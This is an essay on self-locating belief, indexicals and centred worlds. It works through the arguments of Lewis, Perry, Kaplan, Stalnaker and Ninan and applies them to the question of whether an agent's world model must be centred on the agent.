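# Centred worlds and self-locating belief: whether an agent's world model must be indexical

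## The question and the terms it needs

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about one's own place in the world, such as where one is, what time it is, or which person one is. Philosophers distinguish them from beliefs about what the world is like, because it seems possible to be right about everything the world contains and still not know one's own place in it. This raises a question about any agent that acts with some foresight, whether a person, a rat or a robot. Such an agent has some picture of its surroundings. Must that picture be centred on the agent, or could it describe the world from no particular point of view, so that any other agent could use it equally well?

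The simplest case is a plan of a six-storey library that shows every room, staircase and shelf without mistakes. Someone at a desk in another city can learn from it that the map room is on the fourth floor and that the shortest way from there to the street is down the east stairs. Someone lost inside the library can learn the same things and still not get out, because a route from the map room only helps a person who knows how to get to the map room. Adding a red dot and the words "you are here" leaves the shelves and staircases on the plan unchanged and tells the reader in the other city almost nothing new, but it lets the lost reader turn the route into steps, such as left, along the corridor and down.

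The "you are here" dot on a library plan is correct only if the plan hangs in the right place. Suppose the library prints a copy for every landing, each with the dot in a different position. If a caretaker hangs the fourth-floor copy on the fifth floor, the plan itself is still accurate, but the dot will mislead anyone who trusts it. The dot can also be correct on an out-of-date plan that is missing half the shelves.

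In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) used this image for an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, which has plenty of books but "no helpful little maps with a dot". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) uses it too, with a warning that "location" must be read broadly. A person may know the place and the hour and still not know which person in a true story she is. In this report, *pointer* means the information the dot supplies about which individual and which time in a described world are the agent's own.

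### Indexicals, character and content

"You" and "here" are *indexicals*, expressions whose referent depends on who uses them, when and where. Other examples are "I", "now", "yesterday" and "that dog", and the term also covers elements of thought that behave the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* explains that an ambiguous word such as "bank" has a small, fixed number of meanings that a dictionary can list, whereas an indexical such as "you" has one meaning that lets it refer to any number of people.

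The apparent paradox goes away once we separate two things that "meaning" can stand for, which *Demonstratives* (Kaplan 1989) calls character and content. The *content* of a sentence is what someone says by uttering it on a given occasion. The *character* is the rule, known to every competent speaker, that determines the content on each occasion. For "I", the rule is that it refers to the speaker or writer. Kaplan's example is "I was insulted yesterday". If Ann utters this sentence on Tuesday and Bob utters it on Wednesday, Ann has said that Ann was insulted on Monday, and Bob has said that Bob was insulted on Tuesday. The sentence and its character are the same, but the contents differ, so one of them may be right and the other wrong. To repeat on Wednesday what she said on Tuesday, Ann has to change her words to "I was insulted the day before yesterday".

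Kaplan represents both as functions:

- character: context → content
- content: circumstance → truth value

A context includes at least a speaker, a time, a place and a possible world. A circumstance is a situation, actual or merely possible, in which one asks whether what was said is true. The actual context first supplies the person and the time, and one then considers how things stand with that person at that time in the circumstance. The order matters when someone says "I wish I were not speaking now". She is silent in the situation she wishes for, so looking for "the speaker" there would pick out the wrong person or nobody.

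The words "You are here" on the library's landings have the same character on all six floors and a different content on each. The scheme allows for being lost, since a speaker can understand the character perfectly and not recognise the content. Kaplan remarks that he might use "here" on two occasions without realising he was in the same place both times.

Theorists disagree about how many ordinary expressions are indexical. Almost everyone accepts "I", "now" and "that". Some add "tall" (tall for a philosopher, or for a basketball player?), "ready", and words of perspective such as "left" and "behind". Others explain how these words vary with context by what speakers convey beyond the content of their words. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore proposed a test that uses reports of speech. If Smith says "I am hungry", Jones cannot truly report it with "Smith said that I am hungry",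 but if Smith says "Mary is a philosopher", Jones can truly report it with "Smith said that Mary is a philosopher". The test is controversial, particularly for the adjectives, but it gives a rough sense of what makes an expression indexical in form, which an ordinary proper name is not.

### Reference and world models

*Reference* is the relation between a representation and the thing it stands for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) concentrates on words, especially names, but also counts concepts, pictures and mental maps among the things that can refer. We need this broader sense here because the elements of an agent's model may not be words.

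"World model" is a looser term. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms hold working models of the physical world and can try out actions in them before acting. The team also reports that AI researchers do not agree on what a world model is or what it should predict. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines the term broadly. For Zhu, a world model is anything a system has learned about how its environment is arranged, what condition it is in or how it changes, provided that this helps the system to understand, predict or decide. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines a world model more narrowly, as one that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What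 Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, and leave the effects of actions to later work.

For a question about agents the effects of actions had better stay in. So a *world model* is the internal structure from which an agent predicts what will happen, including what would follow from its own actions. Zhu writes the setting down as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that must act without seeing everything. Leaving out the index that Zhu uses for different environments, it comes to two lines:

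- s₍t+1₎ ~ p(· | s₍t₎, a₍t₎)
- o₍t₎ ~ p(· | s₍t₎)

At time t the world is in a state s, the agent performs an action a, and the next state depends, perhaps by chance, on both. The agent never sees s itself, only an observation o that depends on it. This notation doesn't settle how a model should describe the state. A robot's model could give the position of each chair as a distance and angle from the robot's camera, or as a pair of coordinates on a grid painted on the floor. The Shanghai team list "locality" among the basic properties of a world model, meaning that an agent's limited resources often restrict its data to one region, while things outside that region keep influencing it. Locality concerns where the agent's evidence comes from and leaves open what form a description built on that evidence has to take.

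An *egocentric* representation gives positions relative to the agent. A robot might represent its charging dock as two metres ahead and a little to the left. An *allocentric* representation gives positions relative to a frame that does not move with the agent, such as the room, where the dock is against the north wall, a metre from the corner. When the robot turns on the spot, every direction in the egocentric representation changes, but the allocentric one changes only in its entry for the robot's heading, if it has one.

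### Three readings of the claim

With these terms in hand, "a world model must be indexical" turns out to have at least three readings.

The weakest claim, the *position claim*, is that the model needs a pointer. To act on a description of the world, an agent needs information about which part of the description is itself, here and now. The stronger *format claim* is that the model must describe things by their relation to the agent, so that its contents are more like "the thing in front of me" than "the thing by the north wall". The *reference claim* is about how the elements of a model come to stand for anything. It is the claim that causal links running from the agent's position fix what every element refers to, including elements that look objective, such as a proper name or a grid coordinate. Reference that works this way is *causally indexical*, whether or not the expression looks indexical.

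One of these claims can hold without another, though they are easy to confuse. The library plan with its dot has a pointer but not an egocentric format. Li and his co-authors describe a machine version, a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a real living room. A camera turns the state of the room into an image, and a neural network turns the image into commands for the motors. A simple function can read M off an internal state of the network, where M is the robot's own state on a floor plan of the room. Li and colleagues count M as a world model when going from the room through the camera and the network to M gives the same result as going from the room to M directly, by simplifying the room into a plan. They stipulate that M is enough to determine how the robot should move. So this robot has what the position claim requires, on an allocentric map. The motors still need commands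 like "turn left", and something must convert a place on the plan into a turn of the wheels. But the format claim is about the model, and this model's description of the room is not relative to the robot.

The opposite is also possible. Someone who wakes up between two bookshelves may know very well how her surroundings are laid out relative to her, with a shelf within reach on her right and a lit doorway some way behind. She needs no dot to mark her position in this egocentric picture, because she is always at its origin. But she may have no idea where that origin falls on the library's plan.

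Names are the easiest way to separate the reference claim from the other two. Saul Kripke pointed out that most people who use the name "Feynman" know only that Feynman was a physicist, which doesn't distinguish him from other physicists. Yet when they ask who Feynman is, they are asking about Feynman. The causal theory of reference, which Kripke, Peter Geach and Keith Donnellan developed at about the same time, explains this by the name's history. Somebody once gave a person the name, typically while looking at him, and later speakers picked it up from earlier ones. A speaker today refers to the person who was originally given the name, even if she can't identify any of the speakers through whom it reached her.

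A name's referent can depend on the speaker's position without the name being an indexical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a garden owner who has heard of the French general and names a hedgehog Napoleon. A neighbour who hears the name over the fence and a historian who learns it from books then utter the same sound but refer to different creatures, because they stand in different places in a web of causes. "Napoleon" is still not an indexical in Kaplan's sense, because no rule known to every competent speaker leads from the context to the hedgehog, as one does to the referent of "I". Kripke's own view is that the owner has introduced a new name, or at least a new use of the old one. The dependence on position lies in how the name acquired its referent, and such a name can still appear on an allocentric plan, for example as the label of a room.

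The position claim does not entail the reference claim either. Descriptivism, the older rival of the causal theory, holds that a name refers to whatever uniquely fits the description the speaker associates with it. On Kaplan's theory, a description like "the person who invented bifocals" has the same content in every context. If all reference worked through descriptions of that kind, the reference claim would be false, but the reader lost in the library would need her dot just as much. The causal theory, meanwhile, covers only names. Extending it to every element of every world model is a much bigger step and needs a separate argument.

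The debate took its present shape in 1979, when Perry, in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, and Lewis used cases of lost hikers and ignorant gods to argue that the usual philosophical account of belief cannot accommodate beliefs about one's own place in the world. Hector-Neri Castañeda and others had raised similar objections in the 1960s. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, moved the issue from belief to reference in *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), where he asked how there come to be distinct objects for a subject to refer to. Jessica Taylor, who has worked on the theory of AI alignment, drew on Smith's book in a series of posts in 2020 to argue for something close to the reference claim in full generality. On her view, even "the physical world" picks out what it does only from some standpoint.

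## Why complete objective knowledge can leave an agent lost

Perry and Lewis set out to refute the view that belief is a relation between a believer and a proposition, and that a proposition is true or false of a world as a whole. On this view, a proposition can't be true for one inhabitant of a world and false for another, so two people who believe the same proposition are either both right or both wrong. Lewis had held this view himself until shortly before he attacked it. For him, a proposition was a set of possible worlds (complete ways things might have been), and to believe it was to take the actual world to be in that set.

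The case against this account consists largely of short, rather odd stories, and it is often unclear which story supports which argument. Some of the arguments' premises are also much more plausible than others. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-locating beliefs, Andy Egan and Michael Titelbaum call the account the Simple Picture and identify three arguments against it. In the argument from ignorance, somebody knows every relevant proposition but still has something to learn. In the argument from difference, two people accept the same propositions but differ in some belief that affects what they do. In the argument from sameness, two people share a belief, but what they share could not be a proposition.

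### Ignorance

Lewis took the example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, from Perry's *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977). Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. Perry claims that however much he reads, Lingens won't know who or where he is until he is ready to say "I am Rudolf Lingens", and to add that this place is aisle five on floor six. Lewis explains that each book lets Lingens rule out some of the worlds he might be living in. But a single world contains many readers in many aisles, so he can't work out which reader he is by ruling out worlds.

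Lewis also admits that the books may well help Lingens find his way out. Lingens can see and hear, so he knows what sort of scene he faces. If he reads that exactly one person in the world faces such a scene, and that this person is Lingens in aisle five, he is no longer lost. But he didn't work this out by reading alone, because he also relied on his belief that he himself faces such a scene, which was already self-locating.

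Lewis's two gods don't have even this much help. They know exactly which world they inhabit, and so they know every proposition that is true in it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more than before, though there was no true proposition left for him to learn. In a form that Egan and Titelbaum think both Lewis and Perry could accept, the argument runs:

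1. Each god lacks some belief, and his lacking it is a kind of ignorance.
2. Each god already believes every true proposition about his world, and it is not ignorance to lack belief in the false ones.
3. So what each god lacks is not belief in a proposition of that kind.

Lewis makes the second premise true by stipulation, so the argument depends on the first, which is about whether a god with complete objective knowledge could still be ignorant of anything. Frank Jackson's knowledge argument against materialism has the same structure. Jackson gives a subject all the knowledge of one kind, relies on our sense that she still has something to learn, and concludes that there must be knowledge of another kind. Such an argument is only as reliable as our judgement about the case, and the case of the gods is very far from anything we have met.

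Examples of agents who know every objective fact and are still lost more or less have to be contrived, because most people have some description of themselves that they take to fit nobody else. Suppose Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library, thinks he is the only bearded man in a plaid shirt who is reading a biography of Lingens. He can then work out where he is from the objective fact that the bearded man in plaid with that biography is in the Stanford library. To keep him lost, the storyteller must make him doubt that this description, or any other he might accept of himself, fits only him. This is why the literature includes universes with two indistinguishable halves and pairs of amnesiacs with identical streams of experience.

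A defender of self-locating belief can reply that the description helps Lingens only because he believes that he himself is the man in plaid. Egan and Titelbaum grant that the reply has some merit, but they think the argument loses force because the defender is now insisting on the theory instead of giving doubters a reason to accept it. That seems right about who has persuaded whom, but it matters less to the question of what an agent needs. People are seldom lost in the way the gods are, because they can look down and see the plaid shirt, which teaches them something that isn't in any book.

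Lewis gives a more ordinary example in the same paper. An insomniac lies awake all through the night of 13–14 February 1978. He knows this and knows where he is, but he wonders what time it is. Because his state of mind hardly changes from hour to hour, he cannot tell 3:49 a.m. from the moments around it. This kind of ignorance can therefore arise without a second god, when one person's state of mind stays nearly the same over time.

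### Difference

Arguments from difference can use ordinary cases. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, pushing his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Eventually Perry realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped and straightened the sack. A change of belief seems to explain why he stopped, and Perry would express the new belief as "I am making a mess". He then asks what happens to the explanation if we replace "I" with another expression that refers to him.

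A name cannot replace "I" in the explanation of why John Perry stopped. "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believes that he is John Perry. Perry remarks that "I came to believe that de Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained it just as well if he had also believed that he was de Gaulle. A description such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi" has the same problem, and it might also not fit him. If he had shaved, or gone to the A & P instead, and forgotten about it, his belief about the bearded philosopher would be false, but he would still be making a mess.

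Even a true belief about the right man may not make Perry stop if he doesn't realise that he is that man. If there were mirrors at the ends of the counter, he could see his own reflection, take it for the shopper he was chasing, and correctly believe that the man he saw was making a mess. He would then push his cart faster to catch up with him.

Perry's other examples in the paper concern time and place. A professor believes all morning that the department meeting starts at noon. At noon he sits motionless in his office, and he gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts now. In a later version of the story, Perry notes that "noon" and "now" refer to the same moment, so the two sentences seem to express the same proposition, yet only the one with "now" explains why anyone would rush off. In the other example, a man who wrote a hiker's guide to the Desolation Wilderness is standing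 beside Gilmore Lake. He knows the best route out from Gilmore Lake but doesn't move because he isn't sure which lake he is looking at. If he took a true-or-false exam on the area before and after he worked this out, his answers would be the same, unless the exam included sentences like "That is Gilmore Lake in front of me".

In all these stories somebody finds something out, so a defender of the Simple Picture can reply that the shopper may have learned a new proposition, much as someone does who learns that Clark Kent is Superman. Ninan's *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?* takes this reply seriously, and a later section returns to it. (*De se*, "about oneself", is Lewis's term for self-locating attitudes.) Ninan instead uses a case from Perry's 1977 paper in which nobody is confused about who anybody is. A bear attacks one of two hikers, whom Egan and Titelbaum call John and David.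 John, who is being attacked, curls up into a ball and David runs for help, though both know what is going on.

1. A difference in belief explains why John curls up and David runs for help.
2. John and David believe the same relevant propositions: that a bear is attacking John, that it is not attacking David, and so on.
3. So the difference is not a difference in which propositions they believe.

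The second premise is easy to grant, because people looking at the same bear usually agree about it. We can also suppose that both hikers want the bear not to maul John. The argument depends mainly on the first premise, which requires that the hikers differ in what they believe, and not merely in where they are.

Ninan supports this claim by appeal to two roles we ordinarily give the contents of beliefs and desires. Contents are what people agree on when they agree. They also explain action, so we expect people whose beliefs and desires have the same contents to act alike, other things being equal. John and David agree on how things are and on how they should turn out, so by the first principle their beliefs and desires have the same contents, and by the second David should curl up too. But nobody would expect him to. Ninan thinks it would be a mistake to explain this by some disagreement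 that the story leaves out, since the two have the same view of the situation and differ over which person in it each takes himself to be. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever appeal instead to what actions are open to each hiker, a response that belongs with the question of whether action needs indexical thought at all.

### Sameness

David Hume, alone in his study in 1775, thinks "I wrote the *Treatise*". Heimson, who is a bit crazy and believes he is Hume, thinks the same words alone in his own study.

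1. Hume and Heimson share a belief.
2. Hume's belief is true and Heimson's is false.
3. They inhabit the same world, so any proposition about that world is true for both of them or for neither.
4. So what they share is not belief in a proposition of that kind.

Here too the argument depends mainly on its first premise, that Hume and Heimson believe the same thing. One could object that Hume believes that Hume wrote the book, that Heimson believes that Heimson did, and that these are two different beliefs. Lewis replies that Heimson's head may match Hume's in every respect relevant to belief. If the two still believed different things, then "beliefs ain't in the head". Lewis thinks that would defeat the purpose of assigning objects to beliefs, which is to characterise states of the head by what causes them and what they cause.

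Many philosophers deny that beliefs are in the head. Ninan also points out that Lewis's reasoning seems to work as well without the word "I". In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, Oscar lives on Earth and his double lives on a distant planet where a different substance, XYZ, fills the oceans. What is in their heads matches, and each thinks "water contains hydrogen", but only Oscar is right. A follower of Lewis can reply that beliefs about water are covertly first-personal too, because they are really about the liquid that fills the lakes "on my planet". That may be so, but showing it requires a theory about words like "water", which Heimson's delusion doesn't provide.

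Much of the argument needs only a weaker premise, which doesn't require two people to have identical mental states. Everyone in Kennebunkport who knows where they are is in a state that leads them to say "I am in Kennebunkport" and to behave accordingly. Perry says something similar about responsible professors who have thought that the department meeting is starting now. Those down the hall go to it, those across campus curse, and those on leave smile. In his terms, they share a *belief state*, but being in that state gives each of them a different belief. Lewis prefers a different account of what people believe. On his view, Hume and Heimson each ascribe to themselves the property of having written the *Treatise*, which only Hume has.

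Unlike arguments from ignorance, sameness and difference arguments also extend to desire. If Ann wants to lead and Bob wants to follow, they favour exactly the same worlds, the ones where Ann leads and Bob follows, but nobody would say that they want the same thing.

### Are the two gods possible?

Robert Stalnaker, another philosopher who treats the contents of belief as sets of possible worlds, accepts that Perry's stories show something but denies that there could be two such gods, because a god who really knew everything would know which god has which thoughts. Suppose the god on the tallest mountain is thinking about goats and the other one about snow. A god who notices that he is thinking about snow can then work out which god he is. Noticing his own thought is already a bit of self-location, as Lingens's perceptions were, but it would end his ignorance. So Lewis must suppose either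 that the gods' thoughts are exactly alike or that a god can't tell his own thoughts from his neighbour's. Lewis's only explanation is that the gods may have an equally perfect view of every part of their world, and so can't identify the perspectives from which they view it.

Suppose the two gods' thoughts are exactly alike. They are still two thoughts, one on each mountain, and Stalnaker's account relies on this. On Schwarz's (2015) reconstruction in *Stalnaker on self-location II*, a thinker can have beliefs directly about a particular thought of his own. A god who wonders where he is leaves open both a world where this very thought occurs on the tallest mountain and one where it occurs on the coldest. He doesn't know which is actual, so, contrary to Lewis's description, there is a proposition he doesn't know. For Stalnaker, ignorance of one's place is always ignorance of which world is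 actual.

*Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* states the principle exactly. Leaving times aside, write (w, i) R (x, j) when, for all that individual i in world w knows, he is individual j in world x. Stalnaker's constraint is then:

- if (w, i) R (x, j) and (w, i) R (x, k), then j = k.

The constraint is that a person may be unsure who he is only by being unsure which world he is in. Lingens can satisfy it when he gets hungry among the shelves. For all he knows, he could be in the actual world, where he is Lingens and Lingens is hungry, or in another, where he is Perry, Perry is hungry and Lingens has recently eaten. So he knows that he is hungry without knowing that Lingens is. The two gods violate the constraint, because each could, for all he knows, be either of two individuals in a single world.

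A difficulty with this answer is that it requires a god to be undecided between two worlds that differ only in which god is which. In both, one god throws manna from the tallest mountain and another throws thunderbolts from the coldest, and the worlds are alike in every other quality too. Philosophers call such differences *haecceitistic*, from a Latin word for "thisness", and not everyone believes in them. Schwarz's *Stalnaker on self-location* (2008) worked out an extreme version in which thisness is the only thing essential to a person, who might therefore have been a cockatoo or a poached egg. Schwarz later withdrew this as a reading of Stalnaker, but on his later reading Stalnaker still needs contents that involve particular objects, not just their qualities.

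Lewis had anticipated the move and thought it wouldn't help even those willing to accept its commitments. Call the two worlds W and V, and suppose the god on the tallest mountain of W knows that his world is W. For all he knows, he could still be living on either of two mountains in W. Since he knows every truth about W, he knows the proposition he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain". But he doesn't know that his sentence expresses that proposition, because the same sentence would express a falsehood if the other god said it.

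Stalnaker has to reply that a god who knows that W is actual thereby knows where in W he is. Schwarz finds this hard to accept. Suppose two agents begin with no information and end up knowing everything about W, including which inhabitant each of them is. On Stalnaker's view, each had always ruled out being the other in W. So the first agent was certain, before she had any evidence, that if W was actual, she was not the second. Stalnaker might dismiss agents without any information as science fiction, but he could hardly do so while taking Lewis's gods seriously as an example.

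This dispute matters less to the question about agents than one might expect. Even Stalnaker marks an individual in each world compatible with what someone believes, to link that person to their place in that world. In his example, a description may tell him that Bob Stalnaker is at the east end of a parking lot on Monday afternoon, but he can use it only because he knows that he is Bob Stalnaker and that it is Monday afternoon. Schwarz thinks Stalnaker's theory doesn't entitle him to say this, but also points out that some such link must help explain action. Two people who want to meet may both know that the first has to turn left and the second right. They have the same beliefs and desires about the world, yet they turn different ways. Stalnaker and Lewis can agree that a purely qualitative description doesn't tell an agent where it is, but they disagree about whether what is missing is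 another fact about the world.

### From belief to world models

The hikers case is the best evidence because it requires neither gods nor two people with identical internal states. If it succeeds, it supports the position claim for agents like us, who act on a picture of the world that other people can share. John and David could have the same picture, down to the last tree, but neither could respond sensibly to the bear without some information about which person in it he was.

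This does not support the format claim. The hiker who wrote the guide walks out of the wilderness by the route he already had in mind, and his trail-by-trail description of that route does not depend on where he is standing. At the lake, he matches one place in the description to the place before him. He would express the match by saying "in front of me", and perhaps people can find their place only through such thoughts. But that would be a claim about how they get the pointer, and the description they attach it to could stay the same. Lewis remarks that a map without its "you are here" dot isn't misleading in the way that a map without its railways would be.

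The cases don't support the reference claim either, because in describing them we already assume that "Lingens", "Gilmore Lake" and "noon" refer to something, and that people in different positions can have beliefs about the same things. If such words can refer to things only by way of the speaker's position, then Lewis's gods rely on their positions even to know about the two mountains. The cases leave open whether words do refer in this way.

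## Centred worlds and how centred beliefs change

Lewis needed possibilities finer than whole worlds to describe what the two gods don't know, so he used positions within a world. Philosophers usually write such a position as a *centred world*, a triple (w, t, i), where w is a possible world, t is a time and i is an individual who exists in w at t. The pair (t, i) is the centre, and it corresponds to the red dot on the library plan.

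### Centred propositions

A *centred proposition* is a set of centred worlds. What a hiker would express by saying "a bear is attacking me" is the set

- p = {(w, t, i) : a bear is attacking i at t in w}.

Ninan, in *Self-Location and Other-Location*, explains what it takes to believe a centred proposition p, which is a set of centred worlds. A centred world (w′, t′, i′) is compatible with someone's beliefs if i′ has, at t′ in w′, every property that she now takes herself to have. She believes p if p contains every centred world compatible with her beliefs, and her belief is true if p contains the triple of her actual world, the present time and herself. Suppose two hikers each believe "A bear is attacking me", but one of the attackers is a man in a bear suit. Both hikers believe the same p, the set of centred worlds in which a bear is attacking i′ at t′, but p is true only for the hiker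 whose attacker is a bear.

Centred propositions correspond one to one with properties. The property of being hungry, for example, corresponds to the set of all triples in which i is hungry at t in w. Conversely, any set of triples corresponds to the property that individuals have at exactly the times and worlds listed in it. This assumes that every set of triples, however arbitrary, defines a property, which Lewis already accepted for other reasons. Ascribing a property to oneself, in Lewis's sense, is therefore equivalent to believing a centred proposition.

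Beliefs about what the world is like are a special case of centred belief. To believe that bears hibernate is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where bears hibernate, and everyone in a world has that property if anyone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls centred propositions of this kind "boring" and reserves "interesting" for those that are true for only some of a world's inhabitants or only at some times.

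Ninan warns that none of this reduces self-locating belief to something simpler, because the definition of compatibility already mentions what a person believes about herself. The notation makes the structure of such beliefs easier to see, but it doesn't explain what makes a hiker's or a robot's state a belief about itself.

With centred worlds we can describe the two gods' ignorance in terms of *credences*, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Call their world w, the god on the tallest mountain T and the god on the coldest mountain C. Each god has credence 1 in w and divides it between two centres:

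- credence in (w, t, T) = 1/2
- credence in (w, t, C) = 1/2

Each god is certain that somebody throws manna from the tallest mountain, since this holds at both centres, but he has credence 1/2 that he throws it himself. If he then sees a thunderbolt leave his hand, he can rule out the first centre and give all his credence to the second without changing his opinion about what the world is like.

The formalism doesn't require an equal split. A god who had some reason to think he was the manna-thrower could give T a credence of 0.9 and still know every truth about w. The equal split comes from a principle of indifference, on which someone who can't tell apart two positions in a world should give them equal credence. Milano (2018), in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, describes a restricted principle of this kind as generally accepted, but argues that it conflicts with Bayesian reasoning.

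### A new belief, or a new way of believing

Perry kept ordinary propositions as the objects of belief but complicated the relation between them and the believer. His belief states work like Kaplan's characters. Each maps a believer's situation to the proposition she believes by being in that state in that situation. In the version of the supermarket story with mirrors, the shopper already believes of the man he sees that the man is making a mess, but doesn't realize that he is that man. Perry holds that the shopper finally stops because he comes to believe the same proposition in a new way, whereas Lewis holds that he acquires a belief with a new content, because he now ascribes to himself the property of making a mess.

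Ninan doubts that the difference is more than verbal, since centred propositions can also be used to classify Perry's belief states. Weber, in *Being at the Centre*, defends centred contents on the grounds that contents should help to explain what people do and reflect differences in how people take things to be. Suppose both gods find out which god they are. Each has ruled out every world except w, so their beliefs have the same possible-worlds content, {w}. But one takes himself to be on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest. Centred contents reflect this difference, because the first god believes {(w, t, T)} and the second {(w, t, C)}.

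Perry could answer that the gods differ in their belief states. Weber accepts this but replies that the states then play the role of contents, and that the same state can be right for one inhabitant of a world and wrong for another, as Lewis said of contents. Weber still prefers centred worlds, partly because they are simpler and partly because probability theory applies to them unchanged. One can assign credences to sets of centred worlds just as one can to sets of ordinary worlds.

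The choice between Lewis's and Perry's accounts makes little difference to what an agent's world model has to store. Suppose two robots have identical memories, containing a floor plan and the entry "position: cell 2", but one robot is in cell 2 and the other is in cell 3. A follower of Lewis would say that the two memories have the same content, which is true for the first robot and false for the second. A follower of Perry would say that the robots are in the same state, but that this state has a different content for each robot, about that robot. Either way, the engineers write the same entry. It doesn't need to name the robot, because each robot's memory controls only that robot's wheels.

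Both theories support the position claim, because on either one a floor plan without such an entry would omit something the robot needs. Neither supports the format claim, because the w in (w, t, i) can be any possible world, and the notation doesn't restrict how an agent's model should describe it.

### What a centre is, and why one might want several

*What Are Centered Worlds?* (Liao 2012) uses variations on Perry's supermarket example to show that the centre is harder to define than it looks. Quine's centres were points in space and time. But suppose a conscious ghost occupies exactly the same place as Perry while he pushes his cart. "I am the messy shopper" is true for Perry and false for the ghost, yet they have the same coordinates and so the same centre. Most philosophers now pair a person with a time, which separates Perry from the ghost but causes problems if time travel is possible.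 If an older Perry has come back to that moment and is standing in another aisle, two men are John Perry at that time, and only one of them is making a mess. Adding coordinates to the person and the time would separate the two Perrys, but it would not separate a ghost from his younger self if he travelled back to the very place he once occupied.

Liao's method for constructing counterexamples works against any account that picks out centres by only some of an individual's features, since two individuals could share all of those features. Liao sees two ways to avoid this. A centre could include every feature an individual might have, or we could treat centres as primitive, so that times and places only indicate which one we mean. On Liao's reading, Lewis took the second view. One can also deny that there could be ghosts or time travellers, but Liao points out that this too is a substantial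 metaphysical commitment, and not everyone who uses centred worlds would accept it. For robots in corridors, (t, i) is enough, since they don't travel in time. But coordinates alone might not be enough even for ordinary software, since two programs can run on one computer.

Communication also gives a reason to mark more than one individual in a centred world. In a story of Lewis's, two duplicate prisoners are in duplicate dungeons. The left-hand door leads to freedom and the right-hand door to the gallows. Both prisoners know this, but neither knows which dungeon he is in. In *Centered Assertion*, Torre (2010) adds that one prisoner overhears the guards and tells the other, "You are in the dungeon on the left." The hearer has learned something that could save his life, but the speaker can't have passed on a centred proposition that he believes himself. The hearer should now believe "I am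 on the left", which would be false for the speaker.

Torre's solution is to represent the conversation by *multi-centred worlds*, which have a sequence of marked individuals, one for each participant. Let @ be the actual world, L the man who is in fact on the left, and R the man on the right. If we list the hearer first, the two possibilities are:

- (@, ⟨L, R⟩)
- (@, ⟨R, L⟩)

The speaker's remark rules out the second possibility, so each prisoner can work out his own position from the one that remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the multi-centred worlds describe the state of the conversation, and that each participant's own beliefs can still have a single centre.

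Ninan uses extra markers for thoughts about other people. In an example of Quine's, Ralph sees a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and thinks he is a spy. On Lewis's account, Ralph has this belief by ascribing to himself the property of seeing exactly one man in a brown hat, who is a spy. On this account, a belief about a particular person or thing involves some relation through which information reliably reaches the believer, and that relation is part of what he believes. Every belief about a particular thing would then be a belief about how that thing is related to the believer.

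Ninan objects that the account doesn't extend to imagination. Ralph can point at the man in the brown hat and imagine never having seen him. If the same analysis applied, Ralph would be imagining that the man he sees is a man he has never seen, which is impossible, yet what he imagines seems coherent. Ninan therefore gives the man a separate marker, so that Ralph need not see him in the imagined situation. This is some evidence against the format claim, because it lets Ralph represent the man without representing any relation between them. It doesn't affect the reference claim, since the second marker may stand for the man only because Ralph has seen him.

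### A case against centred contents

Caie and Ninan (2025), in *First-Person Propositions*, argue that problems about communication are a reason to give up centred contents of belief. If people believe ordinary propositions, two people agree when they believe the same one, but it's much less clear what agreement is if people believe properties. For example, Hume and Heimson both ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, yet they plainly disagree about who is Hume.

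Caie and Ninan assume only that two people don't agree if one is right and the other wrong, and that one person's belief in one property never counts as agreement with his belief in a different one. They don't try to refute every definition of agreement that a follower of Lewis might offer. They then describe a conversation in the Stanford library. For all Lingens knows, he could be Lauben, another amnesiac who is actually there, or Harold, an amnesiac at Harvard in some other world v. Lauben thinks that he himself is either Lauben in the actual world or Harold in v. The problem is to find a property that Lingens could ascribe to himself and know that he was agreeing with Lauben.

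If he chooses the same property and he is Harold in v, the property holds of him and not of Lauben, so they don't agree. If he chooses a different property and he is Lauben, he has two different opinions about himself. He can't rule out either possibility, so there is no property that he could know to be the right one, although it seems that Lauben could simply tell him what he thinks.

A second result concerns a more familiar sort of ignorance. Lingens now knows who he is but doesn't know whether he is talking to Lauben or to Harold, and the man says that he is tired. A follower of Lewis would presumably say that Lingens should come to believe that the man talking to him is tired. But Caie and Ninan assume that if two beliefs agree, they could not have differed in truth value. The man talking to Lingens might have been someone else, who was wide awake while Lauben was tired. Lauben's belief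 would then have been true and Lingens's false, so the two beliefs don't agree in this sense. The second result is therefore only as plausible as this demanding notion of agreement. Someone who thinks that a conversation succeeds when the hearer forms a belief that suits his own position can reject it. The prisoner who walks free supports that view, since he seems to have understood his neighbour well enough.

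Caie and Ninan still accept that people ascribe properties to themselves. They use Stalnaker's case in which Albert is in the kitchen, Boris is in the basement, and each knows who and where they both are. The two men believe the same propositions, but Albert takes himself to be in the kitchen and Boris takes himself to be in the basement. Caie and Ninan conclude that the propositions a person believes don't determine where he takes himself to be, and they consider two theories of what else is needed to determine this.

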